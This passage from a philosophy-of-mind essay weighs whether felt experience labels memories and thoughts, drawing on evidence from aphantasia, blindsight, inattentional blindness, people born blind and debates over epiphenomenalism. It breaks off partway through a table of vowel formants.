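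Images also seem to affect how much an imagined event matters to someone. Ji, Radomsky and Andrade (2026), in *Seeing is believing*, asked 32 people with aphantasia and 48 with normal or strong imagery to write a sentence expressing the hope that someone they loved would be in a car accident, and then to imagine the accident. Those with aphantasia reported less anxiety and guilt, felt less responsible, and had less of an urge to cancel out what they had written, but both groups considered the accident about equally likely and serious.

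Everyone wrote the same sentence and made similar judgements about the accident, but the people who could picture it reacted more as if it were real. This is some of the best evidence for value labels. In earlier studies, people with aphantasia reacted less than others to frightening stories but not to frightening pictures, so they are not simply less emotional.

However, the people with imagery had also given more detailed accounts of the accident, so the groups differed in information as well as in feeling. Those with imagery were also more likely to do something to cancel out the sentence, but differences in age and in beliefs about the power of thoughts explained this, so the evidence concerns only the feelings people reported.

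### Vivid imaginers and vivid memories

Comparisons between people can miss an effect that occurs within each person. In a study of 60 people and 40 scenes, Duckett and Simons (2026) found that the vividness people reported on a trial predicted their accuracy on that trial, but a person's general vividness score did not predict their accuracy.

These findings can both be true, though they may look contradictory. In an invented example, Anna and Ben each remember 40 scenes and rate the vividness of each scene from 1 to 5.

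| | Less vivid half | More vivid half | Average rating | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | rated 1, 12 of 20 correct | rated 3, 18 of 20 correct | 2 | 30 of 40 |
| Ben | rated 3, 12 of 20 correct | rated 5, 18 of 20 correct | 4 | 30 of 40 |

Anna and Ben both become more accurate as their vividness ratings increase, going from 60 to 90 per cent. But Ben's ratings are twice as high as Anna's on average, and he is no more accurate. A rating of 3 therefore indicates high accuracy for Anna but low accuracy for Ben.

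One possible reason is that people use the scale differently, so Anna's 3 feels just like Ben's 5. Another is that Ben's images really are more vivid, but he and Anna have each learnt what is normal for their own memories. The experiments on imagined gratings also suggested that people compare an image with their own usual imagery.

This matters because a label has to help people choose among their own memories. The woman needs to know whether her memory of the mug is clearer than her memories of things she only meant to do, and other people's memories are irrelevant to that. The results for single trials suggest that vividness contains information about which memories to trust. Researchers who looked only at general scores would conclude that vividness has nothing to do with accuracy, and might dismiss it as useless.

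But vividness could contain this information without improving anyone's memory. Looking carefully at the mug would probably make the woman's memory of it more vivid and more accurate. Vividness would then be like a fuel gauge, which predicts how far a car will go without making it go further. A gauge can still be useful if the driver looks at it, and labels would likewise be useful if people consulted them. To show that people do consult vividness, researchers would have to change it without changing the stored information, and see whether people's choices changed.

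### Whether people with aphantasia have unconscious images

People with aphantasia might do well because they have mental images but do not experience them. Brain scans seem to give this idea some support. In *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding* (2025), Chang, Zhang and colleagues scanned people with aphantasia as they tried to picture things. The attempt activated the primary visual cortex, which processes picture-like information, although the people experienced no image, as UNSW's *Mind blindness decoded* (2025) explains. The researchers could also decode what people were trying to picture, using a computer program that learned which patterns of activity went with which content and then identified the content from new patterns more often than it would by guessing.

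Scholz, Monzel and Liu replied in *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery* that these patterns are not images, because they do not resemble the patterns that occur when people see the same things. The barcode on a tin of tomatoes differs from the one on a tin of peaches, so a scanner can tell the tins apart, but neither barcode looks like the food inside. Brain activity could similarly differ between two imagined things without representing how either looks.

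Monzel, Digard and Zeman list what brain activity would need in order to count as unconscious imagery. It should

- occur in the right sensory system, such as the visual system for visual imagery;
- differ according to what the person is imagining;
- resemble the activity that occurs when the person perceives that thing;
- have the same effects on behaviour as conscious imagery.

Chang and colleagues' results meet the first two conditions, but Scholz and colleagues deny that the results meet the third. Researchers can test the third condition by training a program on people's brain activity while they look at things, then checking whether it can identify what people imagine.

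Other experiments have had different results. Cabbai and colleagues played sounds, such as a flock of seagulls, to people. In those with aphantasia, they could decode the sounds from the primary visual cortex when people just listened, but not when they tried to picture the scene. This is nearly the reverse of what Chang and colleagues found. *Aphantasia*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes decoding the tilt of striped patterns in a very small sample of three people with aphantasia.

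Purkart, Delem and colleagues (2025), in *Are there unconscious visual images in aphantasia?*, looked for unconscious images through their effects on behaviour. People learned to associate colours with striped patterns, so that a colour might call up its pattern without any effort to imagine it. In people with aphantasia, the colours did not affect what they saw in a binocular rivalry test. Purkart and colleagues conclude that people with aphantasia cannot form the images at all. But people with aphantasia often see things in their dreams, so their visual systems can probably produce images in some circumstances.

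The dispute affects what normal performance shows about felt qualities. Suppose Chang and colleagues are right, and the woman's brother has an unfelt image of the mug. If he relies on that image and chooses the scarf as well as she does, the information has the same effect on his choice without being felt. This would be strong evidence against the fifth requirement of the labelling hypothesis, that the experience itself has to matter. But researchers have not shown that people with aphantasia use the decoded patterns to answer questions about foxes or cherries.

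If Scholz and colleagues are right instead, the brother lacks both the feeling and the picture-like information, and relies on something else, such as facts. His success would show that people can do these tasks without qualitative detail, but not whether the feeling matters in people who have that detail. His weaker reaction to an imagined accident would also be hard to interpret, because either the missing feeling or the missing information could explain it.

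On either view, aphantasia is a problem for Dessalles and Zalla's claim that people are always in hybrid states. Tooming and Jakapi (2026), in *Aphantasia as a challenge for humean abstraction*, raise a similar problem for Hume's theory that people think about general kinds of thing by using images of particular ones. They argue that unconscious images would not solve this problem, because the theory requires people to use their images in specific ways. Dessalles and Zalla can reply more easily, since a thought could include a quality from another sense. In *A cognitive profile of multi-sensory imagery, memory and dreaming in aphantasia*, only 26 per cent of people with aphantasia reported no imagery in any sense, though those people evidently think too.

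### Knowing where things are without seeing them

The questionnaire for aphantasia asks mostly about how things look, but people who cannot picture how something looks may still be able to imagine where it is. Psychologists distinguish object imagery, which represents colour, shape and texture, from spatial imagery, which represents position and movement. Monzel, Digard and Zeman describe Balaban and Ullman's similar distinction between physical simulation and graphical rendering. A video game, for example, has to calculate where everything is before drawing it on the screen. The woman's brother might work out whether the mug fits on the narrow shelf through a similar calculation, without picturing the mug or the shelf.

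Several findings suggest that aphantasia affects only object imagery. *A cognitive profile* found that people with aphantasia reported much weaker object imagery but normal spatial imagery. Liu and Bartolomeo found that people with aphantasia were slower in every area tested except space. Participants in a study by Monzel, Leelaarporn and colleagues said they had no trouble finding their way around.

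*A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* describes some studies in which people with aphantasia did as well as others on spatial imagery, some in which they did better and some in which they did worse. Li, Coutrot and colleagues (2026), in *Aphantasia is associated with spatial memory and navigation difficulties*, found that people with aphantasia had trouble finding their way through complex virtual environments. Aphantasia may not be a single condition, which would explain the mixed results. Phillips (2025), in *Aphantasia reimagined*, proposes that the word covers a range of deficits, each of which leaves other kinds of imagery intact.

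If people with aphantasia keep their spatial imagery, they still have part of what a mental image provides, so their success at spatial tasks is poor evidence that images are useless. It is unclear whether spatial imagery has a feel of its own. Knauff and Johnson-Laird think people can use a spatial representation without being aware of any picture, but a person doing this might still have a sense of where things are.

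Spatial imagery could supply only part of a perceptual label. Of the five qualities in the earlier example, the angle of the handle and the distance are spatial, while hue, lightness and gloss are not. With ten levels of each quality, the two spatial ones give 100 labels instead of 100,000. The brother could use them to tell whether a mug's handle is on the left or the right, but not to tell the red mug from a pinker one in the same position. If he can remember the colour as precisely as his sister does, as Thorudottir and colleagues' result suggests, he must have kept it in some form other than a picture he can see.

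## Sight without reported experience and colour knowledge without sight

People with aphantasia still experience the mug when they look at it, so it is hard to tell whether that experience matters to their later thinking. Patients with blindsight offer a more direct test. After damage to the primary visual cortex (V1), they can guess well about things they say they do not see. If they use information about these things without experiencing it, detail can affect judgement without being felt. People blind from birth are nearly the reverse case, since they have concepts of colour but have never seen colour.

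### D.B. and G.Y.

Blindsight is possible because the eye also sends signals to the brain by routes that bypass V1. These routes are smaller than the main one, but Weiskrantz (1996), in *Blindsight revisited*, points out that they contain five times as many fibres as the auditory nerve.

Lawrence Weiskrantz's first patient, D.B., lost the left half of his visual field in 1973, when surgeons removed a malformation from the right side of his brain. Weiskrantz and colleagues then asked him to guess about things in the blind half. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* reports that D.B. moved his eyes only roughly towards where a light had flashed, but could point to it well. He could also tell an X from an O, and a horizontal line from a vertical one, far more often than by chance. In these forced-choice tasks, patients have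 to pick an answer even if they think they are only guessing.

The most studied patient, G.Y., damaged his left V1 in a road accident when he was eight. In some conditions he can almost always tell which way something in the blind half of his visual field is moving. He can also name colours there while reporting no experience of colour. In one experiment, Weiskrantz gave him two keys for the direction of a moving spot and two more for saying whether he had had any experience of it, however slight. As the spot's contrast fell, G.Y. reported an experience on far fewer trials but still got the direction right.

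Stray light entering the healthy half of the visual field cannot explain these results. Patients could not detect a light that fell on the natural blind spot, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, but could detect the same light just outside it, in the area they called blind. However, only a minority of people with V1 damage have shown blindsight, so most of the evidence comes from a few patients.

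*Can blindsight be superior to 'sighted-sight'?* (Trevethan, Sahraie and Weiskrantz, 2007) describes an experiment with D.B., who was then in his sixties. Faint stripes appeared in one of two time intervals, and he had to say which. He was right 87 per cent of the time when the stripes were in the blind half of his visual field, and 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, when they were in the healthy half. But he reported some awareness of the stripes in 80 per cent of the blind-half trials. He said it felt as if a finger were pointing through the screen, and denied that it was like seeing. When the researchers mixed trials for the two halves together, he was right 84 per cent of the time with the blind half and reported no awareness. His accuracy had barely changed, so either he did not need the awareness to choose correctly, or he had become less willing to report it.

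### What the patients do not do

Patients with blindsight rarely act on what is in the blind half of their visual field unless someone prompts them. Block's argument about the thirsty patient and the glass of water relied on this. Ian Phillips (2021), in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, thinks the example is fanciful, because these patients cannot make out objects in the blind half, and most would use their healthy half to find a drink anyway. He also mentions T.N., a patient with damage on both sides of the brain, who walked down a corridor avoiding obstacles without help.

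G.Y. also had trouble using the information in an unusual way. In an experiment by Persaud and Cowey, a patch of stripes appeared in the upper or lower part of his blind half. When they asked him where it was, he was right 64 per cent of the time at high contrast. When they asked him where it was *not*, he still chose its actual location 62 per cent of the time. He had no such difficulty in his healthy half. Someone who knows where a thing is can normally avoid it as well as point to it.

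The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey studied a monkey with blindsight in Weiskrantz's laboratory. His *Phenomenal consciousness* (2025) reports that D.B. was astonished by his own success and did not regard the ability to see as his. Humphrey thinks felt sensations make people treat their perceptions as their own. Felt sensations would then be a kind of label, though a very general one. But a patient who thinks he is guessing might disown his answers simply because he cannot tell where they come from.

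### Blind or cautious

Phillips argues that blindsight is a poor and unusual kind of conscious vision. On this view, patients experience something in the blind half of their visual field, but it is so unlike ordinary seeing that they seldom say they see it.

The argument uses signal detection theory, which separates how well people can detect something from how willing they are to say it is there. Suppose the visual system's response to an empty screen varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and its response to a faint light varies around 2. People say "yes" only if the response exceeds some criterion.

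| Criterion | Says "yes" when there is a light | Says "yes" when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (neutral) | 84% | 16% |
| 3 (cautious) | 16% | 0.1% |

Now suppose the light appears in one of two intervals and the person has to say which. They can pick the interval with the stronger response, which requires no criterion, and they will be right 92 per cent of the time. The cautious person would therefore deny seeing most of the lights but do very well at "guessing" when they appeared, much as D.B. and G.Y. do. Such a cautious criterion is plausible, since Azzopardi and Cowey measured G.Y.'s at about two standard deviations above neutral, as in the second row.

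If patients are merely cautious, different instructions should change what they report. Stoerig and Barth flashed a bright light at many places in G.Y.'s blind half. He hardly ever pressed a key when told to press it if he *saw* something, but he pressed it for large parts of the same area when told to press it if he was *aware* of something. In another study, G.Y. knew where a flashing black disc would appear, and he judged its timing correctly on 98 per cent of trials at one location and 97 per cent at another. He reported awareness on nearly two-thirds of those trials and said he was "seeing a lot". In *Seeing without Seeing?*, Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) ran three experiments with another patient, G.R., and also concluded from the last one that her vision was conscious but severely degraded.

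Caution could also explain why G.Y. pointed to the stripes he was supposed to avoid. He might have chosen the place with the stronger signal unless he judged that he saw the stripes there, and only then chosen the other place. If he hardly ever judged that he saw them, he would have given almost the same answers to both questions. This is consistent with the results, but nobody knows whether he followed such a rule.

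The philosopher Matthias Michel and the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau accept that patients are aware of some things, especially fast-moving ones with high contrast. But in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, they reply that a vague awareness of *something* cannot explain how a patient knows which way a line is tilted. They suggest that patients may learn to notice side effects of unconscious vision, such as their own eye movements, and so know that something has appeared without experiencing what it is. They also discuss S.L., the patient in Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi's *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight* (2016), whom Phillips cites as evidence that awareness and performance are linked. S.L. did no better than chance on four of five tasks while reporting awareness more than half the time.

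### Why the scores have to match

Conscious vision usually provides more information than blindsight. If a patient got 95 per cent of answers right in the healthy half of the visual field and 65 per cent in the blind half, any difference in what they later remembered or did could come from the difference in information. To find out what conscious experience adds, researchers have to equalise performance in the two halves and see what still differs.

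In 2011, Persaud and colleagues weakened the stimuli in the healthy half of G.Y.'s visual field until he performed equally well in both halves. He reported awareness on 43 per cent of trials in the healthy half and 3 per cent in the blind half. Michel and Lau consider this strong evidence that awareness can differ even when visual ability is the same. If G.Y. had been generally cautious or tired, he would have been cautious about reporting awareness in both halves.

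But people can get equal scores using quite different information. Phillips gives the example of two people who can both tell whether a traffic light means stop. One is colour-blind and goes by the position of the lamp, while the other cannot recognise shapes and goes by its colour. They have different experiences even though they score the same. G.Y. may likewise have had an experience in his blind half that was good enough for the task but too odd to count as seeing.

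People with normal vision have shown something similar. Lau and Passingham showed people a diamond or a square, followed by a second shape that interfered with seeing the first. People identified the first shape equally well at delays of 33 and 104 milliseconds, but were less likely to say they had seen it at the shorter delay. Jannati and Di Lollo pointed out that the two shapes seem to merge at the shorter delay and look separate at the longer one. People might therefore have been less likely to report seeing the first shape because it looked different, not because they were less conscious of it.

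Michel and Lau respond by distinguishing a *response criterion*, which determines what a person says, from a *perceptual criterion*, which determines whether activity in the visual system produces any experience. They argue that a perceptual criterion must exist because neurons that respond to elephants sometimes fire when there is no elephant, yet people do not constantly experience faint elephants. They also cite an experiment in which researchers directly altered activity in the visual cortex of mice, which made the mice more or less ready to respond but hardly affected how well they could detect things. The changes in activity came unpredictably from one trial to the next, so the mice were probably not adjusting their strategy. If G.Y.'s cautiousness is perceptual in this sense, he has no experience of most of the things he denies seeing.

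Phillips thinks the second criterion is unnecessary. The dispute is partly about still objects. G.Y. is worse at saying whether one is present than his score at choosing which of two intervals contained one would predict. *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys* (Yoshida and Isa, 2015) found the same pattern in two monkeys with V1 damage on one side. A criterion that varies from trial to trial could produce this pattern, because it makes yes-or-no answers less reliable but does not affect choices between two intervals. Both sides can accept this explanation, but Michel and Lau suggest that the criterion varies because G.Y. has no experience to base it on. People who see normally can say "yes" if the object looks present, but G.Y. has to keep working out how strong a hunch is enough.

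If that is right, experience does something useful, since it gives people a stable standard for judging their own perceptions. G.Y.'s bets in the 2011 study also suggest this. He was as willing to bet on his answers in the blind half as in the healthy half, but his bets matched his accuracy less well. An invented example shows how this can happen when the overall scores are equal:

| | Correct when betting high | Correct when betting low | Total correct |
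|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy half | 45 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 70 of 100 |
| Blind half | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 70 of 100 |

G.Y.'s bets separate right answers from wrong ones in the healthy half of his visual field, but not in the blind half. If the labelling hypothesis is correct, a felt quality should help with roughly this kind of sorting. Phillips objects that betting was a poor measure, because the pay-offs made it sensible for G.Y. always to back his own answers. The traffic-light problem applies here too. The visual system might send poorer information about how reliable its signals from the blind half are, which could explain the bets whether or not G.Y. had any experience.

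### Missing what is in plain view

Most people sometimes fail to notice things in front of them. In a famous experiment, about half of the people counting basketball passes in a film did not notice a woman in a gorilla suit walk through the scene. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, and many take it to mean that people have no experience of what they miss.

Studies of inattentional blindness rely on a single question, such as "Did you notice anything unusual?" Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, asked more than 25,000 people about what they had missed. In the first experiment, people judged which arm of a cross was longer. On the last trial, a red line also appeared to one side. About 29 per cent said they had noticed nothing unusual. When told there had been a line and asked which side it was on, 64 per cent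 of this group answered correctly. In another experiment, people who had missed the line still named its colour correctly more often than chance would predict.

Some trials had no extra object, so the researchers could measure how cautious people were. In the largest experiment, an orange or green shape crossed the screen for five seconds while people counted how often white squares bounced off the edges. Of those shown the shape, 71 per cent said they had noticed something, as did 7 per cent of those shown nothing extra. Under the theory Phillips uses, these figures imply that people with a neutral criterion would have said "yes" about 84 per cent of the time when there was a shape. On this model, nearly half of those who were shown the shape but said they had noticed nothing did so because they were cautious.

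The effects are small, however. Among people who had missed the moving shape, sensitivity to its colour was equivalent to getting about 52 per cent right, and sensitivity to its form to about 55 per cent. Each person had only one surprise trial, so these figures are group averages. If 27 per cent of the people who missed the red line knew where it was and the rest guessed, 64 per cent would be right overall, although most would have had no information. Nartker and colleagues partly answered this by looking at 204 people who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing. As a group, they still did better than chance, at roughly 60 per cent, but a minority with real information could have produced that average too.

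The study weakens the inference from "no report" to "no experience", because people who say they noticed nothing may have had a faint experience they distrusted or had half forgotten. It does not show that they did, since unconscious perception could also have helped them guess. The same doubt applies to the evidence from D.B. and G.Y., and to some extent to the evidence from people who say they have no mental images.

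### Unconscious qualities

Rosenthal identifies mental qualities by what they let people tell apart. He argues that patients with blindsight have such qualities without being conscious of them.

Rosenthal's best evidence is an experiment by Norman and colleagues. They flashed a coloured stimulus, then covered it with a second one so that people did not consciously see the first. The first stimulus affected how people responded to the second if the two surfaces had the same colour, but not if they only reflected the same light. The unconscious state therefore seems to have matched the conscious one in apparent colour, which depends on more than the light that reaches the eye. Rosenthal concludes that both states had the same quality.

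In Diana Raffman's work, by contrast, people consciously saw everything they were shown. They looked at pairs of coloured patches whose wavelengths slowly increased. Whenever they judged two patches to be the same, they adjusted a disc to match them. Their settings followed the increasing wavelengths fairly steadily, even though they had called the patches in each pair the same. Rosenthal takes this to mean that the qualities of their experiences differed in ways they were not conscious of. But "same" is also a report, and people may use a cautious criterion when making it, so they might have experienced a difference too slight to mention.

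Critics can also say that Rosenthal has changed the subject. If a quality is by definition what an experience is like for someone, then a state that is not like anything for anyone has no quality, however well it distinguishes colours. But whether or not we call them qualities, if unfelt states can carry the exact red of a mug, in the same arrangement of similarities and differences as felt ones, then they have everything that perceptual labels need to be distinct and combinable. Dessalles and Zalla would then have to say what the feeling adds. Rosenthal also argues that people tell things apart only by their qualities, but that argument bears on whether qualities have any effects.

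Phillips doubts that any perception is unconscious. In *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis* (2021), Phillips replies to Jacob Berger and Myrto Mylopoulos, who hold that both science and common sense take unconscious perception for granted. Phillips thinks researchers should start from the simpler view that all perception is conscious, and give it up only if the evidence requires it. That simplicity is a modest advantage, since everyone agrees that much of the visual system's processing is unconscious.

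### Whether unfelt perception can justify a belief

A woman who sees a red mug has a reason to believe there is one in front of her. Philosophers disagree about whether D.B. has the same kind of reason to believe there is an X in the blind half of his visual field.

In *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness* (2019), Declan Smithies argues that perception gives people reasons to believe things about the world only if it is conscious, and that this applies even to Block's invented patient. The patient's thoughts about the blind region might be right every time, but to him they would seem to have no source. He could gain a reason to believe them by checking how often he had been right, but the woman does not have to check her own record before believing what she sees.

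In *Unconscious perceptual justification* (2018), Berger, Bence Nanay and Jake Quilty-Dunn present a dilemma for views like Smithies's. If being conscious is a matter of what a state does, such as making information widely available in the brain, they see nothing in the best theories of this kind that would make a perception a reason for belief. If being conscious is something more than what a state does, it is mysterious why only conscious states should justify beliefs. Smithies can reply that every theory of justification has to start somewhere, and that the way things look is as good a place as any.

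Phillips attributes another argument for Smithies's conclusion to Fred Dretske. It holds that patients with blindsight do not act on the information unprompted, so the information cannot be their reason for acting. Phillips replies that they use it to make deliberate choices when asked, which is very different from an involuntary twitch.

The labelling hypothesis is about what causes people to trust a memory or treat something as important, so it does not depend on who is right. A feeling could have that effect without giving people a good reason. A feeling might also be what entitles the woman to her belief, even if her brain would have produced the same belief without it.

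### Colour knowledge in people born blind

John Locke thought that someone born blind might learn that marigolds are yellow but could not understand what this meant. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny compared what 20 adults blind from birth and two groups of sighted adults knew about how animals look. Participants ordered animals by size and height, and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. Blind and sighted participants agreed fairly well about everything except colour.

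The pattern of disagreements between blind and sighted people suggested that blind people work out how animals look from what kind of animal they are and where they live. They might reason, for example, that a bat has a mammal's skin texture and a bird's shape. This does not work well for colour, because closely related animals often have different colours, and colour was where the two groups disagreed most. If blind people had learned mainly from descriptions, such as "elephants are grey", they should have known colour best, because it was the feature sighted people found easiest to put into words.

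A second study, *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), by Kim, Bedny and two colleagues, tested people's understanding of colour as well as their knowledge of facts. Blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups reasoned about colour in the same way. Both judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to share a colour than two cars were, and they gave similar explanations. They also made the same kinds of inference about invented objects, for which they could not have memorised any facts.

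This is evidence against Locke and supports the view that much reasoning with colour concepts does not need colour experience. A blind friend of the woman's could work out that her mug's colour does not affect how well it holds tea, or that the other mugs in the set are probably red too. Words would help the friend much less in matching a scarf to the mug, because RED covers too many shades.

Some language models have been trained only on text, so they offer another way to estimate how much sensory structure words contain. Xu and colleagues, in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (2025), compared several models' ratings of about 4,400 words with people's. The models' ratings matched people's most closely for features such as emotion, less closely for the senses, and least for bodily movement. Models also trained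 on images came closer to people's ratings of visual features. Marjieh and colleagues, in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2024), found that models' judgements of colour similarity reproduced the colour wheel. So text seems to contain much information about how colours relate to one another, but it is not a full substitute for perception. Language models are only loosely comparable to people born blind, because blind people can touch, hear and move, and no person has read as much as a language model.

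People can also know an object's colour without using it to judge similarity. In 2007 Andrew Connolly, Lila Gleitman and Sharon Thompson-Schill gave people the names of three fruits or vegetables at a time and asked which was the odd one out. Sighted people's choices depended partly on colour, although nobody had mentioned it. Blind people's choices did not, even among those who knew the colours. This is closer to the kind of evidence that would support the labelling hypothesis, since colour affected which things seemed alike only for people who had seen it. But sighted people also have far more practice in sorting food by colour, and practice with unfelt information might have the same effect.

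Brain scans suggest that sighted people store colour knowledge in two forms. Wang and colleagues, in *Two forms of knowledge representations in the human brain* (2020), compared sighted people with people who had been blind from birth or early childhood. Part of the left anterior temporal lobe, on the side of the brain towards the front, represented the colours of objects in both groups. Other regions, including parts of the visual system, represented them only in the sighted group. The first form of knowledge presumably relies on language and inference, and the second on visual experience. When the sighted woman thinks of her mug, she may be using both.

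If detail from perception persists to the stage where people apply concepts, we would expect to find a sensory store. The scans measured information, so they don't show whether the store contains anything felt. Blind people's brains also develop differently. McCormick and Lange (2025), in *Missing images*, note that the visual cortex depends on early visual input, and that blind people use it for touch, hearing and language. A region might therefore represent colour only in sighted people partly because blind people use it for something else.

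People born blind seem to have felt detail in their memories, though none of it is visual. McCormick and Lange found seven studies of how blind people remember their own lives. In five of them, blind people needed more prompting to recall particular events, but most of the studies that measured reliving found that they relived events as fully as sighted people did. They also tended to report more sounds. The evidence is weak, because the studies were small and mixed people who were born blind with people who lost their sight later. It would still fit the labelling hypothesis, because a blind friend who drinks from the woman's mug could tell it apart from other mugs by remembering its weight and the sound it made on the table.

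## The objection that felt qualities do nothing

A blind friend who recognises the woman's mug by its weight seems to rely on how it feels in the hand. Epiphenomenalists deny that the feeling makes any difference.

People use the word "epiphenomenal" for at least three different claims:

- **Metaphysical.** Physical causes are enough to produce everything people do, so felt qualities have no effects at all.
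- **Evolutionary.** Felt qualities may have effects, but natural selection never favoured them for those effects. They are by-products or accidents.
- **Functional.** Sensory information labels memories and thoughts, and it would do so equally well if nobody felt it.

If either the metaphysical or the functional claim is true, felt qualities do not work as labels now. The evolutionary claim conflicts only with Dessalles and Zalla's explanation of why people have felt qualities, because something can be useful without having evolved for that use.

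### The whistle and the engine

In 1874 the biologist T. H. Huxley compared consciousness to the whistle of a steam locomotive, which the engine produces but which does nothing to drive it. The philosopher Frank Jackson defended a similar view of qualia in 1982, though he later gave it up. The best-known argument for the metaphysical claim today comes from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. Robinson, Maley and Piccinini (2015), in *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?*, set it out roughly like this:

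1. Nonphysical properties are distinct from physical ones.
2. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause.
3. If an effect has a sufficient cause, nothing distinct from that cause also causes it.
4. So nonphysical properties have no physical effects.

Suppose the woman reaches for a scarf because it looks the same red as her mug. Her arm moves because her muscles contract, her muscles contract because of nerve signals, and those signals have earlier causes in her brain. If every step has a sufficient physical cause, a nonphysical look of red contributes nothing to the movement.

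Step 3 has exceptions, such as a firing squad where several bullets are each enough to kill. But it would be strange if everything people did had two sufficient causes. Robinson and colleagues add that the nonphysical cause would still be superfluous, since the action would have happened without it.

Dualists who think feelings have effects can reject step 2. Zietsch (2024), in *Resolving the evolutionary paradox of consciousness*, points out that scientists widely assume this step but do not know it to be true. Dualists who reject it must accept that there are undiscovered laws by which feelings move matter.

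Kim used a similar argument against physicalists who think that mental states are high-level physical states, distinct from the brain activity that realises them. In *Consciousness matters*, Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry (2022) reply using the philosopher Christian List's idea that a cause is whatever makes the difference to whether something happens. Suppose someone puts a pound coin from 2019 into a vending machine. A pound coin from 2020 would also have worked, but a button would not, so the type of coin made the difference rather than its date. Similarly, if several patterns of neural activity could have made the scarf look that shade of red, the look made the difference rather than the exact pattern.

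This is a reasonable answer to step 3 for anyone who thinks looks are physical. But several patterns could also carry the same *information* about the shade, so we cannot tell from List's idea whether the look or the information made the difference.

### Talking about qualities that have no effects

If felt qualities have no effects, they don't affect what people say about them. On this view, the orange look of the woman's mug did not cause her to say that it is slightly orange, and an epiphenomenalist who wrote a book about qualia would have written the same book without having any qualia. Robinson and colleagues ask how anyone could know about such properties.

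One answer is that the quality and the judgement have a common cause. Someone who reads a football result in one newspaper can be confident that another has printed it too. The match caused both reports, and neither report caused the other. Jackson used a similar example to explain how people could know about one another's qualia, and the explanation can be extended to how they know about their own. If one brain state causes both the orange look and the judgement that the mug looks orange, the judgement will be reliable.

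This is not fully satisfying. The reader can check by buying the second newspaper, but the woman can check her qualities only by making more judgements about them, and her zombie twin would make the same judgements with the same confidence.

The philosopher David Chalmers has a better answer, which resembles Balog's account of how people think about a pain they are having. He holds that the quality is part of the judgement, not its cause. When the woman thinks that the mug looks like *this*, the orange look is a component of her thought. Her twin would say the same words but could not have the same thought, because there would be no look for it to contain. The woman's evidence is therefore the look itself, and she does not have to infer the look from its effects.

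On the bus, she no longer has that look in front of her, so an epiphenomenalist has to appeal again to a common cause and say that the brain state that caused the look also caused the memory. With both answers, epiphenomenalism is consistent, but it still rules out felt qualities being labels, because a label has to affect the process that reads it.

### If qualities are brain states

According to the identity theory, an experience is a brain state, not something extra that the brain state causes. On this view, Kim's argument no longer applies, because the look of red is not distinct from the brain state that makes the woman reach for the scarf. The look therefore causes her to reach for it.

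The functional objection still applies. A brass key opens a door because of its shape, not because it is brass, and a steel key of the same shape would work just as well. Similarly, a brain state might both carry information about a shade and be an experience of it, yet guide the woman's choice only because of the information. To test this, researchers would need an unfelt state with the same information, which is why blindsight and aphantasia are so important to the subject.

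Whether an unfelt state could have the same effects as a felt one depends on what feeling is. If a feeling is information that has become available throughout the brain, an unfelt state could not be equally available, so feeling would affect what the state does, much as a key's shape affects which locks it opens. But if feeling depends only on activity within the visual cortex, a felt state and an unfelt one might send exactly the same signals to the rest of the brain. An identity theorist therefore still has to find out which property of the brain the feeling is, and whether that property affects what people remember and choose.

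### By-products and accidents

Robinson and colleagues call it a fallacy to assume, as many people do, that consciousness must be useful because it evolved. Evolution also produces by-products, which Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin called spandrels, after the curved spaces between the arches under a dome. Artists often paint these spaces, but they exist because of how arches and domes fit together. Navels are by-products of the umbilical cord, which is useful. Other traits, perhaps including eye colour, spread by chance.

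A by-product of evolution can have effects. The human cortex is pinkish-grey and reflects light, but selection did not favour brains for their colour. The claim that felt qualities are a by-product is therefore weaker than the claim that they have no effects. If they have no effects, selection cannot have favoured them, but selection may not have favoured them even if they do have effects, so the by-product claim is compatible with the identity theory.

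Calling consciousness a by-product could just be a way of admitting that nobody knows what it is for, so Robinson and colleagues suggest criteria for identifying by-products. A by-product that has lasted a long time cannot be so harmful, on balance, that selection would have removed it, and it should not have an obvious benefit that selection could easily have favoured. It also helps to know what it is a by-product of, and they suggest that consciousness is a by-product of the brain's complexity. This suggestion is weak because not every region of the brain contributes equally to experience, a point Dessalles and Zalla make against similar views.

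Robinson and colleagues also argue that an unconscious creature could perform any biological function that a conscious one performs. Since selection responds only to what creatures do, they conclude that it cannot have favoured consciousness. But selection works on the creatures that exist, so Block's point about the hydraulic computer applies here too. Our ancestors may have labelled their memories by feeling, even if another animal could label its memories without feeling.

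Robinson and colleagues recognise this position and compare the role it gives consciousness to that of DNA. Organisms elsewhere might reproduce without DNA, but those on Earth depend on it. Robinson and colleagues object that consciousness would then be less special than people hoped, but this is no reason to think the position false. The labelling hypothesis requires nothing stronger than this position.

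Some evidence from epilepsy counts against the by-product view. During complex partial seizures, people who appear to be unconscious may keep driving or playing the piano, but they do only what is automatic and seem unable to make new plans. Consciousness might therefore be necessary for planning. Robinson and colleagues reply that the seizure may disrupt consciousness and planning separately.

Dessalles and Zalla reject the by-product view because they think a by-product would be accidental. Their example is the human chin, which appeared when the face and jaw became smaller. Experience, they argue, is different because it systematically accompanies the output of the senses. But a by-product can be systematic too, since everyone who had an umbilical cord has a navel. Their more interesting argument concerns how sounds and colours differ from one another.

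### Vowels and birdsong

The vowels [a], [i] and [u] occur in nearly every language. Phoneticians describe vowels by their formants, the frequencies at which the throat and mouth resonate. In 1952 Gordon Peterson and Harold Barney published these averages for American men:

| Vowel | First formant | Second formant |
|---|---|---|
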